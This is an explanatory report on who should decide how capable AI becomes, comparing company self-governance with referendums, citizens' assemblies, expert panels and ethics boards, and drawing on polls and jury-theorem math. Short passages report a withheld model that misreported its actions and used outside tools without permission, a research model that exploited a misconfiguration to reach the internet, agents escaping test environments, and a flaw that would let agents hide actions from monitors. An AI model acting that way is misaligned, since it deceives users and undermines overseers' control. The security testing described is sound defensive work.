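# Who should decide how capable AI becomes and how it is used: referendums, expert panels and ethics boards

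## What has to be decided about AI, and who decides it now?

AI governance is the set of rules and institutions people use to decide which artificial intelligence systems to build and how to use them. Much of the current argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. These companies also make most of the important decisions about the models, such as how capable the next one will be and who gets to use it. Critics inside and outside the industry want other people to share those decisions or take them over. Their proposals include popular votes, assemblies of citizens chosen by lot, panels of experts, and ethics boards like the ones that review medical experiments. Which of these would work depends on the kind of decision,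 and "deciding about AI" covers several rather different kinds.

### Capability, deployment and inputs

A capability decision determines what AI systems will be able to do, including whether to train a stronger model, how fast, and when to stop. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general ability. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, the company wanted the time to improve its security and its models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches human values and intentions.

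A deployment decision concerns who can use a system, for what, and under which conditions. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI built a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and then chose not to release it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the reasons. In internal tests the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. OpenAI kept the underlying model and hoped to train it further, so the decision affected only other people's access to it.

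Governments and local authorities have more say over inputs such as chips, electricity and land for data centres. The United States, for example, restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. A Chinese laboratory short of chips has to train smaller models or train them later, although Washington does not choose which models it trains. A town council can refuse a permit for a data centre, but this has much less effect because the developer can try the next county. Restricting inputs also makes it hard to target a particular use, since the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a frontier model.

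Capability and deployment overlap more than the definitions suggest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed-off environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move. Use by employees counts as deployment even though the public doesn't see it, and it affects capability as soon as those employees use the model to build its successor. The danger also begins before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, sets two levels of capability that trigger extra safeguards. At the "High" level, the safeguards must be in place before deployment. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires them during development, whether or not it plans to release anything.

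Still, the distinction matters for the choice of institution, because millions of people can judge a released model by using it, while the decision to train the next one has to be made before anyone can try it.

### Facts, values and authority

Logan Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests new models for dangerous abilities. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said that the capabilities a model would need to help make a biological weapon are usually the ones it could use to help make vaccines. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release such a model. Whether the model has those capabilities and how likely someone is to use them to kill people are questions of fact. How much extra risk of an attack to accept for faster vaccine research is a question of values, and two people who agree about every test result can still disagree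 about it. Even if the company has the right facts and defensible values, it also needs the authority to impose that risk on people who would have chosen otherwise.

Capability and input decisions have the same three parts, and people often respond to an argument about one part with an argument about another. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), objects that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build the technology at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. These are claims about facts and values. Even if they are all true, they don't answer Lovely's objection, which is about who had the right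 to choose.

Regulators have a much older practice of separating the factual part of a decision from the value part, and its standard source is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The council is the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering. Congress ordered the study after disputes over regulatory decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances, in which federal agencies struggled to present the scientific basis for their decisions. The report set out a framework that distinguished research, risk assessment and risk management.

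The National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* repeats the 1983 definition of risk assessment as the characterisation of the potential harm to health from human exposure to environmental hazards. The assessment has four steps. Hazard identification establishes whether a substance can cause a disease. Dose-response assessment works out how the frequency of the disease changes with the dose, and exposure assessment works out how much of the substance people take in. Risk characterisation combines these results into an estimate of the expected harm. In risk management, which comes afterwards, an official considers that estimate alongside the costs, the benefits and the law, and chooses a course of action. According to its own history, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already had a document on the cancer risks of pesticides that recommended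 analysing health data independently of economic impact. But the 1983 report gave the separation of risk assessment from risk management its lasting form, and the agency has built the report's principles into its practice ever since.

Two things limit what AI governance can borrow from the report. First, its committee recommended no radical reorganisation because it thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganisation would not fix. The data are even less complete for AI, where some of the disputed harms have never happened and there is no dose to measure. Second, an estimate of AI risk depends on how the risk is managed. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, and argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models. If he is right, an assessor has to estimate the risk separately for each set of safeguards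 that someone might choose, much as a toxicologist has to know the spraying rules before estimating exposure to a pesticide.

The 1983 committee could also take authority for granted, because it was writing for federal agencies that already had their powers from Congress. Much of the dispute over frontier AI is about who should have authority.

### The institutions on offer

A referendum puts a single question to the whole electorate. The result may be binding or advisory. In a ballot initiative, citizens write the proposal and collect enough signatures to force a vote on it, even if officials would rather not hold one.

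A citizens' assembly is much smaller. Organisers draw residents by lot, usually so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. The members hear evidence and question witnesses, often over several weekends, and then make recommendations, which a government or parliament can normally ignore.

Members of an expert panel are chosen for their knowledge, and the panel assesses evidence or advises whoever makes the decision. The 1983 committee was an expert panel whose fourteen members included academics from schools of public health, one from a law school, a member of the car workers' union's health and safety department and an employee of a chemical company. President Trump has suggested a somewhat similar panel for AI, a ten-member committee to oversee safety, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*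 noted that he named no members and did not explain how it would work.

An ethics board is a standing committee that reviews an organisation's projects or products on ethical grounds, case by case. The best-known model is the institutional review board (IRB), which must approve most research on human subjects in the United States before it begins; other countries have research ethics committees. An IRB can refuse permission, which most expert panels cannot do.

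### Who decides today

In a *60 Minutes* interview broadcast by CBS in November 2025, Amodei said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions. The interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one," Amodei answered. "Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He gave this as a reason for regulation. CBS News pointed out that, at the time, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety.

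Several decisions to slow down followed over the next year, all made by the companies. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, while it made its research systems more secure. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 20 and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some of them got out. Training resumed on October 1 after repairs, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

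OpenAI decided when to stop, what counted as fixed and when to start again. Under its procedure, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the result. All three are inside the organisation. Anthropic also made its own decision to delay, without being forced by an incident or asked by a regulator. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if the safety work falls short by January, and Anthropic itself will judge whether it has.

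Governments have some say. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The main instrument in Washington is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord on September 29, 2026, along with OpenAI's president. They agreed to run internal controls on their frontier models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI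 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing.

Amodei wants more than this. In his November essay, he proposes a law that would require testing and create a power to block the training or release of models that cross capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. In a September interview that Lovely quotes, he said he could accept some kind of oversight or joint governance by a combination of elected governments, and that this would take years.

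### Seven tests for a decision-maker

Any body that might take over some of these choices has to be better than the companies at something, and preferably at least adequate at the rest. This report uses seven tests to compare such bodies with the companies.

Competence is the ability to get the factual part right. The companies start well ahead because they build the systems and run most of the experiments on them, but their knowledge is incomplete. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

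Legitimacy is the quality of a procedure that gives people reason to accept its results even when they disagree. A column in the conservative outlet Townhall rightly argues that a vote can supply legitimacy without competence. It also argues against electing AI executives, because they already answer to the market and to a government that regulates the effects of their products. The claim about the market is weak because markets respond to customers, and a person who has never paid for a chatbot can still catch a disease that somebody designed with one.

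Independence means that the decider does not stand to gain from a particular answer. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a scathing post about the delay on the blog Tech Trenches, concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day. The rise does not show that the company slowed down to please investors. But a publicly traded company has a financial stake in every such announcement, whether it delays or goes ahead.

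The same blog objects more strongly to the lack of outside access to confidential information. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the day pretraining begins, so nobody outside can check that a delay took place. Access is possible, since Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff about the pace of its research, but METR had to be invited. An assembly or panel that depends on invitations will see only what the company is willing to show it.

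Public institutions look worst on speed. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The 1983 committee sat for about fifteen months, from October 1981 to January 1983. Amodei estimates that American AI companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra ready for a decision within a month of GPT-6 Astra. A body can act quickly enough by setting rules in advance instead of ruling on each model, but then it has to foresee what the models will be like.

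Because of that Chinese competition, any way of making these decisions must also be judged by whether it can reach across borders. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so in his view an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei appears to think that much can be done domestically. Who is right depends on how long it will take to learn to align far more capable systems, which nobody knows. If Lifland is right, a national referendum or panel could at best settle one country's negotiating position.

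The last issue is the power to enforce decisions. A company can halt its own training at once, which no citizens' assembly can do, but it cannot halt anyone else's. The White House accord does not cover even all the American firms at the meeting, since Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Those who did sign face no legal penalty for breaking it.

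## Where do experts and the public disagree about AI?

Whether it matters who decides about AI depends partly on how differently voters and experts would decide. Pollsters and academics have asked both groups the same questions. The two groups disagree widely about whether AI will do good, but their views on whether governments should regulate it are surprisingly similar. On a few subjects, experts are the more pessimistic group.

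The largest comparison comes from the Pew Research Center, which gets most of its money from the Pew Charitable Trusts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October 2024. The adults belong to a standing panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. To find the experts, Pew listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and wrote to those living in the United States. The expert results represent only the people who replied. The conferences also covered policy, business and ethics, so many of these experts have probably never worked on a frontier model.

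Experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years (56% versus 17%). About half of adults (51%) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts. But majorities of both groups, about six in ten adults and 56% of experts, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, so at least some of the optimistic experts shared that worry.

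More detailed figures are in two chapters of the same Pew Research Center study, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* and *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years*.

| | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Expect AI to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
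| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Expect AI to harm elections | 50% | 61% |
| Expect fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |

The public worries more than experts do about jobs in general, but much less about truck drivers. Uncertainty explains some of the lower public figures. Nearly a quarter of adults had no view about elections, which could account for the gap on that question. But even if the 21% of adults who were unsure about truck drivers had all been pessimistic, a larger share of experts would still have been pessimistic.

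A smaller and newer study, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), found the same overall pattern but more negative views. In 2025 it surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, meaning academics and industry staff who work on AI. Most respondents were European, and they were recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a survey-exchange website. Among the public, 83% considered AI's present effect on society negative, compared with 46% of practitioners. When asked about the effect in ten years, 51% of practitioners gave a negative answer, compared with 15% of Pew's experts on a similar question. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusual, so this is weak evidence that experts have become more negative about their own field.

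A newer survey roughly repeats the public half of Pew's comparison. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked US citizens in February and March 2026 about AI's effect over the next ten years. It found that 17% expected the effect to be positive, the same share as in 2024, and 42% expected it to be negative, compared with Pew's 35%. The expert half is harder to update. In September 2026 several researchers at leading companies publicly described their fears, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Such fears may be less common in the wider field. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, and Karanam, a member of that team, concluded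 in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most were not very concerned about it.

### Polls on building superintelligence

Pew did not ask whether anyone should build superintelligence (also called superhuman AI), meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Much of the polling on that question comes from groups that have their own position on it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support, paid for the best-known poll. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5, 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The institute published the main results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of those surveyed, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated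 development, 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable or should never be built, and 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

The 64% is made up of 34% who would accept superhuman AI after confirmation that it is safe and 30% who would never accept it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher receives money from the institute. The institute sometimes describes the 64% as people waiting for scientific agreement on safety, but no scientific finding would satisfy the 30%.

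The 5% figure has been distorted even more. In Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, turned it into the claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But Bryson Gillette counted 16% who were content with development either as fast as possible or through normal business processes, and another 16% whose views were ambiguous.

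Respondents rated each approach to AI development separately and could support as many as they liked, so the 73% support for heavy regulation is best read as the share who would accept it, which may be larger than the share who would choose it over the alternatives. Regulating AI like software was also popular, with more support than an immediate pause, which got 64%. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular option, so some of them must have supported both.

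The survey's wording probably pushed people towards caution, though it is hard to judge how much. Before the questions on superhuman AI, respondents read that proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, which is a fair summary. They also read that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. That is alarming to read just before giving an opinion, but few respondents seem to have believed it, since few expected expert-level AI to lead quickly to superhuman AI.

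A year later, at the end of September 2026, the same firm polled 1,000 registered voters. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, attributes this survey to Bryson Gillette itself and reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Some of these voters might distrust companies such as OpenAI but tolerate a government or international project. The result resembles that of a 2023 YouGov poll funded by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. In that poll, 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*.

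Support for a pause varies much more between polls. In September 2026 the progressive pollster Data for Progress asked over 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set rules and to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams reported that 68% were in favour and 25% against. The same month, Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 48% supported a pause, 31% supported continuing and 22% were undecided. Leaving out the undecided, the majorities are 73% and 61%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the bill's promise of rules at the end of the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covered a third September poll, of 2,051 adults, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States needed it to compete, and wanted it to go slower.

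*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, directly tested the effect of wording. Support for banning a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, but fell to 38% when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. The same voters preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban on AI by 66% to 21%. A poll that offers only a ban or no rules will therefore find more support for a ban than one with a middle option. Support for continuing development also varies with the alternative. Only 8% of these voters preferred no regulation to mandatory standards, but 31% in the Politico poll wanted development to continue when the alternative was a pause.

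### Four kinds of disagreement

Experts and the public can disagree about AI because they hold different factual beliefs, have different values, trust different institutions, or stand to gain or lose different things. Most disputes mix these causes, but separating them is useful because more information would help with some and do almost nothing for others.

Experts and the public disagree about truck driving mainly over facts. Experts are more likely to expect job losses among truck drivers. They also have a higher opinion of the technology, with 51% of them and 19% of the public telling Pew that AI would drive people around better than human drivers do. Researchers can check that belief against crash records and, eventually, the prediction about jobs against freight companies' hiring. Information could remove most of this disagreement, although the experts might be the ones who have to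 change their minds, since an engineer can understand how a driving system works without knowing who will unload the truck.

The best example of a disagreement about values comes from a survey on whether AI systems could have subjective experience, meaning a point of view of their own, with perceptions and feelings like pain or pleasure. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. The two groups made similar forecasts. The median researcher put the chance of such a system existing at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, while the median member of the public put it at 30% and 60%. But 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build one, compared with 17% of the researchers. Because the groups already make similar forecasts, better forecasts can't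 close this gap. Some of the disagreement may still be factual, since the public was also more likely to think such systems would be dangerous (59% against 46%).

Disagreements over economic policy are harder to classify as differences in values or in beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its academic partners surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 unusually accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. The public may care more about security, or it may have different beliefs about what these programmes cost and whether retraining works. Better information could do much to reduce the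 disagreement only if the second explanation is right.

Trust is an exception, because on average experts and the public barely differ. Pew found that 59% of adults and 55% of experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. For the government's ability to regulate it effectively, the figures were 62% and 53%. Experts differed more by employer, with 60% of those at universities lacking confidence in the companies, compared with 39% of those in private firms. Evidence about how companies behave might settle this disagreement, though teaching people how language models work would not. The evidence would have to come from someone people believed, and one in five of Bryson Gillette's respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

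In Pew's survey, 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, but only 24% of the public did. Both groups could be right, since an engineer's salary can rise while a driver's job disappears. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock (*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Boston 25 News). Most of Pew's experts made a similar prediction. More information would not make Theusch like that prospect, but compensation or another good job might.

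Differing stakes are also apparent in the disagreement over training data. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public thought companies should be able to train models on publicly available material without explicit consent. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since easier access to data can help practitioners' careers while the public sees its own work at risk. The survey of AI researchers at University College London gives this some support, although the gap was much smaller. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of industry staff and 20% of the British public would allow training on any public data. Academics who study AI agreed with the public, which suggests that expertise alone does not produce the permissive view.

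Self-interest doesn't fully explain the disagreement, however. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Some people evidently think AI is bad for society even though it is good for them.

One popular response is to divide the work. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026), a Georgetown policy fellow who also works for IBM, proposes that the public define values and priorities while experts handle the technical implementation. This works well for deciding whether to build machines that feel, but less well for training data, because the experts who write the technical rules might also profit from them.

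### Would the public agree with the experts if it knew more?

Scientists have often assumed that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it, and that teaching them the science will win their trust. Researchers who study science communication call this the deficit model, and most of them use the term as a criticism. Loakman and Lin's call for a better-informed public is close to this view, although they also want practitioners to spend more time with people outside the industry.

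The general evidence for the model is thin. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) pooled nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* and found that people who knew more science were only slightly more favourable towards it. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) studied about 1,500 US adults in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* and found that the most scientifically literate were no more worried about climate change than the rest, and were more divided along cultural lines.

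When experts and the public disagree, the experts are sometimes missing something. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Government scientists predicted that restrictions on selling sheep would last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for years. The farmers had good reason to distrust the scientists, who had relied on how radioactive caesium behaves in a different kind of soil and ignored what the farmers knew about grazing on the hills.

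Knowing more about AI seems to make people less likely to agree with the optimistic experts. Bryson Gillette gave its respondents a 16-item quiz on what AI can already do. Of those who got at least 12 items right, 72% wanted superhuman AI either never built or delayed until confirmed safe, compared with 49% of those who got seven or fewer right. High scorers were also more enthusiastic about several of the benefits, such as curing diseases.

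These results have clear limits. The quiz covered AI's ability to deceive people and to act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who follows the debate about AI risk had an advantage. Low scorers gave weaker support to most of the reasons on either side, and some may have been answering without reading the questions carefully. The pattern also depends on how knowledge is measured. Of the respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, which is consistent with confidence and quiz scores measuring different things. Even so, the high scorers were the least relaxed about superhuman AI, whereas a deficit model would predict that they would be the most relaxed.

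*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and the study, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

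For the main question, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band before the event to the 60–80% band afterwards, though 61% of participants did not change their answer. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and their confidence rose more than any other group's. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it. Estimates did not vary significantly with familiarity before the event, but afterwards people who were less familiar with the subject tended to give higher ones.

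An hour of information therefore moved this audience further from the median AI researcher, who answered 5% to a similar question in a 2023 survey. The comparison is loose because the researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development, and models had improved a great deal since the survey. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with that title, and 93% already thought extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll.

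More important for the deficit model, the survey measured people's opinions but not what they had learned. The newcomers may have understood the danger better, or they may have deferred to a fluent speaker. No comparison group heard the opposite case, and everyone answered the second survey at the event, so the new opinions might not have lasted. Citizens' assemblies try to keep members from deferring to one speaker by hearing several witnesses who disagree.

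## When is a large vote more reliable than a small group of experts?

A voter usually knows less about AI than a specialist does, but there are far more voters, and under some conditions numbers make up for knowledge. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out a set of such conditions in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options by majority vote. It assumes that one option is correct, that every voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and that the voters are independent, so that one person's mistake tells you nothing about whether the next person is mistaken too. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

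$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right, and the sum covers every k large enough for a majority. With three voters at p = 0.70, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% for each voter alone.

If each voter's chance of being right, p, is above 0.5, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows. If p is below 0.5, the majority's chance falls towards zero. The figures for p below are illustrations, since how often real panels and electorates are right is an empirical question.

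| Group | Chance that each member is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 15 experts | 70% | 95% |
| 1,001 voters | 52% | 90% |
| 100,001 voters | 52% | almost 100% |
| 1,001 voters | 49% | 26% |

It would take about 1,700 voters who are each right 52% of the time to match the fifteen experts, or about 6,800 at 51%. At 49%, no number of voters would be enough, and each extra pair would make the majority less likely to be right. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that adding members can make a group of experts more reliable too. A panel of 101 people who are each right 70% of the time would be right in more than 99.9% of cases.

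Adding voters doesn't always make a vote more reliable when their abilities differ. Someone who is right 90% of the time is more reliable alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, which gives the right answer only 79% of the time.

### Errors that voters share

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes, but they have still read the same news and listened to the same people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes and explains that they usually make people right or wrong together.

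Suppose a misleading cue, such as a widely reported but flawed safety test, appears before 30% of referendums. Each voter is right 60% of the time without the cue and 40% of the time with it. A large electorate is then almost always right when the cue is absent and almost always wrong when it is present, so it is right about 70% of the time. A thousand voters are enough to reach that figure, and a hundred million would not improve on it. Applying Condorcet's formula to the voters' average accuracy of 54% would wrongly suggest that a large electorate is almost certain to be right. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) shows that in the extreme case, where everyone follows the same signal, the whole electorate is exactly as reliable as one voter.

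Very little shared influence is enough to make a large vote unreliable. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) uses a standard model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise votes independently. A large electorate is sure to choose correctly even when the leader is wrong if π is below Δ/(1+Δ), where Δ is the difference between a voter's chances of picking the right option and the wrong one. This limit is just under 4% for voters who are right 52% of the time (Δ = 0.04) and about 29% for experts who are right 70% of the time. Above the limit, a large group choosing between two options is right only when its leader is. Karge also shows that if the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes equals π squared. The 4% limit then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0015, which is too small to notice by comparing two voters.

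*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews several results that are more favorable to large electorates, including Pivato's proof that a growing electorate can still find the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small. An electorate made up of many separate circles of influence might meet that condition, but one that gets its news from a few sources probably would not.

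Experts' mistakes can also have common causes. They may have trained in the same departments, work for the same few companies and rely on the same test results. Suppose fifteen experts are each right 70% of the time on average, but their shared data mislead them in one case out of five. Each expert is right 85% of the time when the data are sound and 10% when they are misleading. The panel's majority is then right about 80% of the time, instead of the 95% it would reach if the experts' errors were independent, and appointing more experts of the same kind would barely help. Someone who makes different mistakes might help more, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers could have helped the government scientists who had the wrong soil in mind. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* also describes Ladha's 1992 work, which shows that groups that err in opposite directions can make a majority more accurate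 even when some voters are poorly informed. A panel on the dangers of a frontier model may therefore gain more from one well-informed sceptic at a university than from five more of the developer's engineers.

A high average accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose one model in a hundred would cause a disaster if released, and every voter always votes for release. Each voter is right 99% of the time, far more often than the experts in the table, yet the majority approves every dangerous model. A panel that raised many false alarms would have a worse average but might still be much safer. For a decision like this, how often a group recognises real danger matters more than its average accuracy.

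### Does diversity beat ability?

Another argument against relying on the best experts is that they think too much alike. Hong and Page tested this with a computer simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Simple programs searched for the highest value on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every program had three step sizes between 1 and 12. A program with steps of 1, 4 and 11 looked one point ahead, then four, then eleven, and moved whenever it found a higher value. It stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a team, each program started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no member could improve the result.

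Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best individual programs averaged 92.56, while teams of ten random programs averaged 94.53. The best programs had similar step sizes, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Hong and Page summarised this as "diversity trumps ability" and added a theorem giving conditions under which the result must hold. The political theorist Hélène Landemore has since used the theorem to argue that democracies make better decisions by including more people.

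The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem was false as stated and trivial once corrected. Its assumptions imply that no program always finds the best answer alone and that all of them together always do. The proof also needs unlimited copies of every program, and fifty copies of one program do no better than a single copy. Thompson's example has six different programs. A team of fifty picked at random will almost certainly include all six, so it succeeds. The best fifty out of 10,000 random picks will almost certainly all be copies of the best program, so they fail wherever it does. An employer choosing between applicants learns nothing from this, because applicants can't be cloned and, unlike these programs, can divide up the work.

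Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness. When she built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the typical random team.

Her critics have a better case on the simulation than on the theorem. Kuehn dismissed her mathematical objections as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), but the theorem did need the correction she identified. Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also gives a simpler proof, which supports her view that the theorem contains little. Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation with teams of nine in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), and the random team won 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They then designed teams to cover as many different step sizes as possible, and these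 clearly beat the random ones, so diversity in that sense does seem to explain the result.

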